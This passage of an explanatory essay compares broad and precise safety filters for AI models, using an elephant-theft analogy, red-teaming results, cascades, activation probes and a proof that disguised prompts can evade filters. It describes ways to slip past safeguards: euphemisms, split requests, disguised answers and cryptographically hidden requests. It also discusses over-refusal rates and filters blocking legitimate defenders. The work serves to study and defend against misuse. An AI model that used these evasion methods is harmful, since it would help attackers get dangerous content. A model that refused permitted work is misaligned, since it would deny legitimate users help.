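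A model that has just read about white bears can be expected to contain signs of them, but the result held even when the ban described the animal without naming it. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The banned concept also slightly influenced the answers. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead.

These experiments used older or smaller models than the ones companies now worry about, and a current model may obey a ban more reliably. Still, they suggest that an instruction is a weak barrier. GPT-4's 13 percent failure rate would be a nuisance for a university adviser, but if the banned subject were weapons instructions, the same rate would mean a leak in about one reply in eight, even without a jailbreak.

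A separate classifier works whether or not the model cooperates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) explains that prompts flagged by Anthropic's classifiers never reached Fable 5, so it didn't matter whether Fable 5 would have obeyed an instruction to avoid the subject. The classifier's task is also easier than the model's in one respect, since it has to recognize elephants but never has to write an answer that avoids them. The findings of Ramnauth and Scassellati may also support the use of activation probes. If a subject leaves traces inside a model that is avoiding the word, a probe could detect the subject when a filter that reads only the answer would miss it. They did not test this against people trying to fool the probe, though.

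### Two filters for elephants

The elephant can also illustrate the choice between a broad filter and a precise one. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about animals, and thieves want to steal rare, valuable pink elephants from nature reserves. The company can block any talk of elephants, or try to block only talk that would help someone steal a pink one.

Four people write to the chatbot:

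- A child asks how much an elephant eats in a day.
- A careless thief asks how to sedate a pink elephant and drive it out of a reserve at night.
- A careful thief claims to be a vet who is moving a gray elephant to another reserve, and asks how to sedate it and load it onto a truck.
- A vet who really is moving a gray elephant sends the same message as the careful thief, word for word.

| Who is asking | Filter for any talk of elephants | Filter for harmful talk of pink elephants |
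|---|---|---|
| Child | Blocks the question (false positive) | Allows it |
| Careless thief | Blocks the question | Blocks it |
| Careful thief | Blocks the question | Allows it (false negative) |
| Vet | Blocks the question (false positive) | Allows it |

The broad filter makes two mistakes and the precise filter makes only one, but that one loses an elephant. If the company retrained the precise filter to treat claims to be a vet as suspicious, it would stop the careful thief, but it would also stop the vet, whose message is identical. The choice between the filters therefore depends on the blocking rule, with a lost elephant as the harm from a miss.

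The broad filter catches the careful thief because he can't lie about the animal and still get a useful answer. He can say the elephant is gray, since the same sedative works on a pink one, and he can invent a purpose, since the instructions for loading a truck don't depend on where it is going. But if he says the animal is a horse, he'll get a dose for a horse. A useful answer has to deal with elephants, and a classifier can look for them in both the question and the answer. The color and the purpose are facts outside the conversation, so the classifier has to rely on what the user says about them.

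The precise filter would do much better if pink elephants needed a different sedative. A useful answer to the thief would then have to include the drug for pink elephants, and the classifier could detect that drug without having to infer anyone's motives. The child and the vet would both get their answers. A precise filter can therefore work well when the harmful version of a task needs information that the harmless version doesn't, but it does badly when both need the same information, as in vaccine research.

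### Blocking a smaller subject

At launch, Fable 5's biology filter was close to the filter that blocks any talk of elephants. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports a real counterpart to the child's question. Asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer a few days later. Anthropic describes its blocks as "intentionally broad".

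When Anthropic rewrote the filter in August, it mostly narrowed the subject being policed rather than switching to policing intentions. The new filter lets Fable 5 explain lab results and symptoms, help with ordinary biology lessons, and give healthcare professionals more support in clinical work. But Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, even when people have good reasons for asking. The company says the classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which it can do by judging what a request involves, without knowing whether the user is honest.

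The animal company could do the same by allowing questions about what elephants eat and where they live, while blocking anything about sedating or transporting them. This filter would let the child's question through and block both thieves. It would get three of the four requests right, as many as the precise filter, but its one mistake would be to block the vet, whereas the precise filter lets a thief through.

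The vet is in much the same position as a professional biologist using Fable 5 after the August change. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Both need trusted access, which Anthropic offers to life science professionals through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which has looser safeguards for biology.

Policing the smaller subject works only if the company has drawn its boundary in the right place. If a thief can lure an elephant onto a truck with its favorite fruit, the child's question about food becomes useful for theft, and the filter has to cover feeding as well. Anthropic could face the same problem whenever it exempts a topic that looks harmless, because someone may later find a dangerous use for it. This is one reason to keep a safety margin around the smaller subject.

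### How the broad filter leaks

Even a filter for any talk of elephants won't catch everything. The thief could use a euphemism for the elephant and get the model to use it too, so that the conversation never mentions an elephant. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that testers got the model to give dangerous chemicals innocent names, so that its answers looked harmless on their own. An exchange classifier is more likely to catch this, because its input also includes the part where the user set up the euphemism.

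Disguises of this kind can also make the model less capable. Anthropic measured the effect on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally scored 74 percent, but with some jailbreaks it scored as low as 32 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, since each question has four options. A thief given advice of that quality might well get the dose wrong. But the loss varied with the type of jailbreak, so a company can't count on every disguise ruining the answer.

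The thief could also avoid mentioning the elephant by asking several harmless questions. He might ask how vets calculate doses for very large animals, what kind of truck can carry six tons, and when a particular reserve closes its gates. Farmers, truck drivers and tourists often ask these questions, and a filter for elephants would let all three through. The company could extend the filter to large animals and heavy trucks, but it would then block many more harmless users. The thief could still look for other questions that the wider filter doesn't cover.

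The thief then has to adapt general advice about large animals to an elephant by himself. An expert could do this more easily than a beginner, so the filter protects least against experts. A later search of stored conversations might find someone who asked all three questions, but not if the thief asked one of them elsewhere. No filter closes every gap like this, and there are mathematical proofs that for some models no efficient prompt filter can catch every disguised request.

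Blocking a whole subject also works only if harmful requests can't avoid the subject and most other users can do without it. Biology meets these conditions fairly well, but computer code doesn't, because fixing security flaws is part of ordinary programming, and a model that fixes a flaw also reveals where it was. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, concludes that a company can prevent this only by broadly taking away the model's ability to code.

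## The case for precise filters

Supporters of precise filters see a high rate of false positives as a sign that a filter is unfinished. If a company has to block most of biology to stop a handful of weapons requests, its classifier is still bad at recognizing those requests, and better training may fix that. Marshall and colleagues (2026), who built the BioTIER test of biology safeguards, think some models give out dangerous information and others refuse harmless science for the same reason, which is that developers have too few safeguards aimed specifically at the most dangerous material.

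The bell-curve calculation that favored broad blocking varied only the threshold of a fixed classifier. Attackers' disguises had left the harmless and harmful curves 2 points apart, and better training would widen that gap again.

| Distance between the centers of the curves | Threshold that misses 0.05% of harmful requests | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.3 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 24% |
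| 6 | 2.7 | 0.3% |

Everyone would prefer the bottom row, but people disagree about whether a company can achieve it while attackers keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests. Most of the published evidence comes from filters that Anthropic has built since 2025 to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The same rules with far fewer refusals

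Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness in their prototype's design and thresholds, and it refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. They tested it through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Each tried to find a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about weapons, for up to $15,000. Participants knew how the system was designed, and for most of the program they could revise an entry once after learning which of their answers had passed. Based on usage logs, they together spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

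None of the 113 reports succeeded, which required answering all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant answered only six questions across all of their reports. Many high-scoring answers came from questions reworded to sound harmless, or earned points by being very long. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the filter.

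An attacker who needs every answer in a process may get little use from six out of ten. If the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting every answer is about 0.6 percent for ten steps and 0.004 percent for twenty. Sharma and colleagues used a model of this kind to estimate that their safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude. The model assumes that success at one step doesn't make the next step easier, but a universal jailbreak would make later steps easier. Without such a jailbreak, a filter can let some harmful answers through and still protect well, so it may not need a huge safety margin.

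Sharma and colleagues later improved on the bounty program's prototype, whose robustness supporters of broad blocking could attribute to its 44 percent refusal rate. They applied a better training method to the same rules, and the new filter refused about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic, roughly one twenty-fifth as much. In a sample of prompts from the bounty program, about 14 percent worked on a model with refusal training alone, 0.5 percent worked against the prototype, and fewer still worked against the new filter.

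This suggests that most of the prototype's refusals added nothing to its security. It isn't proof, because participants wrote those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody in the program attacked the new filter directly. Doing so might have exposed weaknesses that the prototype's extra refusals had covered.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues held the rate of false positives fixed and varied the size of the classifier, the amount of training data and the number of ways they reworded the examples. Of the five sizes they tried, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. More training data also helped, as did more kinds of rewording in general. In terms of the bell curves, each of these changes moved the harmful curve further from the harmless one.

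### Different tests for different versions

The version that Sharma and colleagues presented as practical for real products covered only chemical weapons. In a test of about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86 percent succeeded without classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic notes that the rise in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

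The prototype and the revised version were tested differently, so these figures don't show that the revised version was as hard to break. Some of the machine-written prompts were designed to get around classifiers, but each prompt was a single attempt. A person whose attempt fails can think about why and try something else.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system that covered only chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

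Comparing the public challenge with the bounty program doesn't establish how much security the prototype's extra refusals added. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours of the bounty program, and the broad refusals may have helped. But people in the public challenge could check each answer with an automatic grader, which made it much easier to learn what worked, and they faced fewer questions on a narrower subject. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on their methods.

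### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 design used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation. Some attackers broke a request into pieces that looked harmless until the model put them together, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

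A company that wanted to stop these attacks without a new design would have to make both classifiers block more. The output classifier would need to block anything that could be a disguised answer, including many harmless riddles and stories. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a single classifier that processes the request and then the response as the model writes it, evaluating each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. They didn't need to train a new classifier, because the existing input classifier worked well for this.

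In a new round of red teaming, participants looked for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Against the old pair of classifiers, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts. Four of those worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Against the exchange classifier, participants found two in about 226,000 attempts. One worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

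The exchange classifier also refused less of Anthropic's real traffic, 0.038 percent compared with 0.073 percent for the old pair. Moving a threshold can't produce both improvements. The exchange classifier could because it reads each answer together with the question, which often shows whether an odd-looking answer is harmful. But it took 50 percent more compute to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

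### Why a first check can be broad

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a smaller classifier screens all traffic and a larger one reads only what the smaller one flags. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one. They set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it flagged about 10 percent of all traffic. The cascade therefore costs about 43 percent as much as running the larger classifier on everything (1/3 + 1/10). With a newer model for the larger classifier and other software improvements, the total cost fell to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

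The small classifier can be much broader than a filter that blocks requests itself, because its false positives cost much less. Under the earlier rule, a request should be blocked if its probability of being harmful exceeds *c* / (*c* + *H*), where *c* is the cost of wrongly blocking it and *H* is the cost of missing it. With *c* at $1 and *H* at $999,999, the break-even point was one in a million. When a flag leads only to a second check, *c* is the cost of that check. If the check costs a tenth of a cent and the second classifier is usually right, checking is worthwhile for any request with more than about one chance in a billion of being harmful.

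If the cook's mustard question triggers the small classifier but the larger one identifies it as a recipe question, the cook never learns about the flag. Anthropic compares the handoff between classifiers to passing a difficult request up to a manager.

But a cascade can miss a harmful request at either stage. If the small classifier fails to flag it, it never reaches the large one, and if the large one wrongly clears it, it gets through despite the flag. If the small classifier catches 99 percent of harmful requests and the large one catches 95 percent of those, the system catches about 94 percent overall. So the developers have to set the small classifier to flag broadly, and the precision of the whole system depends mostly on the large one.

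The cascade held up about as well as the exchange classifier had. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts, and none of the jailbreaks got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for this version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

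### What an activation probe adds

Running even a small language model on every conversation takes a lot of compute. An activation probe needs far less because it uses signals the main model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

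A probe that checks an answer as the model writes it can easily raise false alarms. One odd token may produce a high score, and a single alarm stops the answer. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time during training, so that the probe responds to a run of suspicious text more than to one high-scoring token.

The training labels posed another problem, because each one describes a whole conversation, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, but only one then turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening toward 50 percent, because half of the conversations that start this way turn to weapons. A probe trained this way would score chemistry lessons in general as suspicious.

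The solution was to weight each token in proportion to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the probe's score at that token (a positive score means harm is more likely than not). A token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much in training as one with a score of −4. The probe can give the chemistry lesson a low score at almost no penalty, even in the conversation that later becomes harmful, but the penalty for confidently flagging a harmless conversation is large. In tests on stored jailbreaks, the probe did best with both the averaging and the weighting.

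The best version of the probe caught almost as many of these jailbreaks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so on its own it would have been a poor filter for scientists. Its main advantage was that it made different mistakes from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The probe's scores matched the classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

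In the final system, the probe screens everything. When its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives the cook's question a slightly suspicious 1 and the classifier gives it a confident −4. The combined score is −1.25, which is below the threshold of 0, so the answer goes through. A well-disguised weapons request might get −1 from the classifier, which would be low enough to pass if the system used only the classifier. If the probe gives it a 3, the combined score is 1.2 and the system blocks it.

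### How strong the results are

Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records what a filter would do without letting it act. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, which cleared about 99 percent of it, so the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. The whole system used about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with it adds roughly 1 percent to the compute required.

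Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the filter and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Cost to run (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
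| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability counts are small enough for luck to matter. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair, a difference that is harder to explain by luck. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, so the conditions varied somewhat.

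Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original classifiers' 0.38 percent, but this overstates the improvement. The 0.38 was an increase over an unguarded model in a small sample of conversations, whereas the 0.05 was the share of a month's traffic that the new system flagged. The new system refused about a third less than a later version of the old design, which Cunningham and colleagues measured at 0.073 percent. It also refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe, so the last step made the system cheaper to run, and perhaps somewhat more secure, but added a few false positives.

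A low average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. If 1 percent of requests were about biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on those, a filter that refused 0.05 percent of traffic would refuse one in 20 of them. That is still far from blocking nearly all of biology, and the red teaming gives no sign that such a precise filter was easier to break than its predecessors. However, the rules in these experiments covered weapons, and the results may not carry over to dual-use research.

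### A broad screen before a narrow block

OpenAI also uses a topic-level filter, but only to decide what to examine more closely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard determines which threat category, if any, the answer falls into, and blocks the answer if that category is high risk. By contrast, the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' cascade looks for jailbreak attempts on any topic.

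The animal chatbot could work like OpenAI's system. One classifier would flag any talk of elephants, and a slower one would then check whether the conversation could help a thief. The child who asks how much an elephant eats would trigger the first check and pass the second. Like any broad filter, the first check would be hard for a thief to avoid, but he could get past the second if he lied well enough about being a vet.

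OpenAI also runs activation probes, which it calls activation classifiers, for higher-risk uses. If a probe suggests that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing wrong, so a false alarm means a short wait for the user.

OpenAI's system still restricts professional biologists. It blocks some dual-use laboratory help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, unless the user's organization has trusted access. But the topic alone doesn't trigger a block, whereas a biology topic nearly always did when Fable 5 was released.

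OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with a two-stage safety system. In a deliberately difficult test, the system caught 94.8 percent of the harmful material in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't publish a corresponding false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how precise the system was.

The details suggest that checking both the request and the answer helps much more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, the request check caught 87.7 percent of harmful cases and the answer check caught 89.7 percent, and together they caught more than either did alone. In cybersecurity, the answer check caught 79.8 percent, and adding the request check raised that by less than a percentage point. If these figures come from the same cases, almost every cybersecurity case that got past the answer check also got past the request check.

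### Can both kinds of error fall in biology?

OpenAI's models have also become better at distinguishing on their own which biology requests to refuse. The following table shows their results on OpenAI's tests without an outside classifier.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
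| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI removed nearly all unnecessary refusals but lost a little safety. That could be a trade between the two kinds of error, although a very favorable one. GPT-6 Astra then did better than GPT-5.4 on all three measures, which a trade can't explain, so the model must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It still refused slightly more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol.

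Outside tests also show that a trade-off remains between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, used BioTIER to test OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 99 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 percent and answered 95.3 percent. For every 1,000 requests of each kind, Astra let through 167 fewer harmful ones than Sol and wrongly refused 37 more harmless ones.

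Results like these depend heavily on who decides what counts as harmful. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 missed about 5 percent of the harmful biology cases in OpenAI's test, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about 34 percent of the harmful biology cases in SecureBio's test. The two tests used different material, and SecureBio pointed out that answers given instead of refusals vary widely in risk. A company can therefore report a low miss rate under its own rules while outside experts think those rules leave out dangerous material.

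In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio found the same trade-off across the models it tested. The models that were best at refusing dangerous requests did worse at answering permitted ones, though they seldom refused ordinary biology questions. Most of their mistakes were on questions closely related to dangerous topics, which experts would also need to think about carefully. SecureBio calls the trade-off "real but bounded" and expects a clearer line between dangerous and harmless knowledge to reduce it.

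If SecureBio is right, a company might need a safety margin around the dangerous material but not across the rest of biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also reports that the best models on BioTIER refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk requests, through training and outside safeguards combined. But these were test questions, and most attackers would disguise theirs more carefully.

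### Google's probes for cybersecurity

Google DeepMind has tried similar methods on cyberattacks, where precision is especially difficult because harmful requests closely resemble those of people defending a network, and even ordinary programming. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team chose thresholds by weighing false positives on ordinary, unrelated traffic more heavily than any other error.

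Long inputs caused the most trouble. Suppose a 10,000-token document contains 10 tokens of harmful material that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is about −0.99, so a probe that averages its scores would miss the harmful material. A probe that takes the highest score would catch it, but one strange token in a long harmless document could also trigger it. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over short stretches of text (10 tokens by default), giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and takes the highest of those averages. Developers can train this probe on short texts and use it on long ones, which avoids training on long texts at more than ten times the cost.

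They also built a cascade, but its probe has two thresholds. The system lets a request through if the probe's harm score is below the lower threshold, and acts on the probe's result alone if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. In one setup, the system used the language model on 8 percent of requests and made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that did better than the language model alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

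When its probe is confident, Google's cascade can act on that result alone, so a harmless request that strongly resembles an attack gets no further check. In the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the Haiku classifier always reads what the probe flags. OpenAI's system blocks an answer only after a separate check confirms the harm. The Anthropic and OpenAI designs give a harmless user a better chance of getting an answer, but they require some extra computing.

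Google has deployed probes based on this research in the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on requests, not on the model's answers. They also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the filter. Their results show that a cascade can separate ordinary requests from harmful ones accurately and without much compute, but they give little reason to expect a precise filter to stop a determined attacker.

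### The biology update of August 2026

Anthropic's change to Fable 5 is the closest thing to a test of precise filtering in a product that launched with broad blocking. On August 7, 2026, after several weeks of work on the biology constitution and comments from experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic replaced the launch filter with a retrained one. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

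Anthropic removed most of the blocks within about two months of the launch, a change that supporters of precise filters could welcome. It did this partly by changing the rules to exempt harmless uses, but such exemptions work only if the classifier can recognize the uses they cover.

A fall in fallbacks doesn't by itself show that the filter became more precise, however, since switching the filter off would eliminate fallbacks entirely. Suppose 10 of those 1,000 requests were harmful. If all 10 are among the 150 that the new filter still catches, Anthropic has removed 850 false positives without missing any of the harmful requests. If only 5 are, the new filter misses half of the harmful requests that the old one caught, but fallbacks still fall by 85 percent.

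To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests each filter misses. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful biology and on dual-use research. It gave no miss rate for either version and didn't say how many hours red teamers had spent on the new one or what they had found. Anthropic had published such red-teaming results for its earlier weapons filters, and just a month earlier OpenAI had published the share of harmful biology cases that its GPT-5.6 safeguards caught.

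## The case against relying on filters

Broad and precise filters both have to classify text that an attacker may have written. Skeptics doubt that wider rules or better training can fully make up for this. They want companies to rely more on other protections, such as checking who is asking, keeping dangerous skills out of a model, or searching for misuse afterward.

### A proof that some disguises always work

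Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for certain models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They imagine a company with a powerful model that it doesn't trust and a filter that screens every prompt first. The filter's developers can train it on real data and observe how the model responds to any prompt, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. The filter must run faster than the model and let through most prompts from some varied source of harmless ones, so it can't block everything.

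Their main theorem is that, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The one Ball and colleagues use starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time:

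*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The number *n* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Take *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so *n* is 77. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on until the tenth result, 16. The person who set the puzzle can take a shortcut. They divide 2^10 by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is 60, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and *t* in the billions, the shortcut is still fast, but repeated squaring takes a great deal of computing.

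In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random choices that go into an innocent text. For example, a writer might flip a coin to choose between "dog" and "cat". If the attacker uses the next digit of an encrypted message instead, the text looks just as random. The model in the proof recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so the digits look like coin flips to it. The harmful bell curve from earlier therefore lies on top of the harmless one, and a filter that blocks 1 percent of harmless prompts will block about 1 percent of these harmful ones.

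The attack depends on a gap in computing power between the model and the filter, because the attacker sets *t* so that the model can solve the puzzle but the filter can't. A filter as powerful as the model could solve it too. Ball and colleagues consider the gap realistic because a company that trusted an equally powerful filter could offer the filter as its product instead of the model.

They also prove versions that don't need the gap, though these make other demands.

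| What the filter reads | What the proof requires | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A specially built model | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | All efficient ones | One-way functions |
| Prompts | A model with a public key that the attacker uses | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption |
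| Prompts and answers | A specially built model, and harm that is hard to recognize | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

Rewriting suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them doesn't solve the problem either. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden watermark in text can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can hide a request that survives it too.

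### What the proof means for real filters

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. Real models don't routinely search prompts for hidden puzzles, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular model has this weakness. They reply that in cryptography, flaws that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum blockchain programs that seemed purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

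The theorem still applies to a filter that blocks a whole subject if the filter reads only prompts. The elephant thief could hide his request in a question about train timetables, and a filter that blocks all talk of elephants would let it through. But in the main proof, the model answers the hidden request in plain language, so a topic-level filter that reads answers would find the instructions for sedating an elephant and could block them.

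The theorem about answers applies less to such a filter than it may seem. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognize, so their result concerns cases where it isn't. Their example is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. In the proof, the harmful content is behind a puzzle that takes so long to solve that no efficient reader, including a human attacker, could read the content without the key. This fits a bad plan whose effects appear only later, but it doesn't fit weapons instructions, which the person who wants them has to be able to read.

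Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters that can't use the model's internals, so it doesn't cover activation probes. The model in the main proof has to decrypt the harmful request before it can answer, so the request then exists inside the model in readable form. A probe might detect it without solving the puzzle, because the model has already done the slow computation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this would work, but it gives a reason to prefer probes over small classifiers that read only the prompt.

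Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that a system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence, so the model itself has to be able to judge what is harmful. But in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026), the LessWrong writer simeon_c argues that training a model to resist persistent manipulation on a forbidden subject can make it misbehave whenever it comes near that subject. The argument rests mainly on one incident, but if it is right, an outside filter has the advantage of not changing the model's own behavior.

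### When attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

In cybersecurity, attackers may not need to disguise their requests. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, made this case in June 2026 after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a suspected jailbreak. The suspected jailbreak largely consisted of asking the model to fix faulty code. Moussouris had read the research behind the decision, and she argued in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that these were ordinary defensive requests.

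Defenders find a flaw, fix it and then test that the fix works. The test has to trigger the flaw, so it contains part of what an attacker would need. Moussouris concluded that a developer can't remove a model's ability to write such tests without making it worse at repairing software. She told The Atlantic that Fable was "working as intended". Willison (2026) reprinted her remarks, along with her statement that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

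According to CyberScoop, dozens of security experts joined Moussouris in signing an open letter that asked the government to lift its restriction. The letter did not oppose Anthropic's own filters. Moussouris criticized those filters after the model came back with a wider safety margin, objecting in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the margin interfered with the routine coding and debugging that defenders do every day. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to block defenders.

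Anthropic accepts much of this. It wrote that all security capabilities are dual use, and that public reporting of vulnerabilities helps defenders more than it helps attackers. But it pointed out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, which is why it blocks the automatic writing of exploits.

When attackers and defenders send identical requests, the probability *p* in the earlier blocking rule is the share of senders who are attackers. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, write that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. If one sender in 10,000 is an attacker, blocking makes sense only when answering an attacker does at least 9,999 times as much harm as turning away a defender. That ratio is plausible for a tool that could shut down a power grid, but hard to believe for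 help with a flaw that every scanner already detects.

Moussouris believes the additional harm is small because attackers can use other models, including foreign ones and open-weight ones that anyone can download and run. Oathout and colleagues found that open-weight models are more likely to help. On 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer 44 percent of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16 percent of the time, and the best two less than 1 percent.

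This shows that an attacker can get an answer elsewhere, though it may not be as good as Fable 5's. But if an open-weight model is an adequate substitute for an attacker, it is often adequate for a defender too, and then the filter hinders defenders less. Moussouris's case is strongest for organizations that can't easily switch, for instance because their rules forbid foreign models.

She also draws on her experience with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", worded so broadly that they covered defenders who share information about attacks. She spent years on the US team that negotiated exemptions. A company can correct its mistakes faster. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities about three months after Fable 5's launch, but defenders had to work around the block in the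 meantime.

### Is the danger in biology real?

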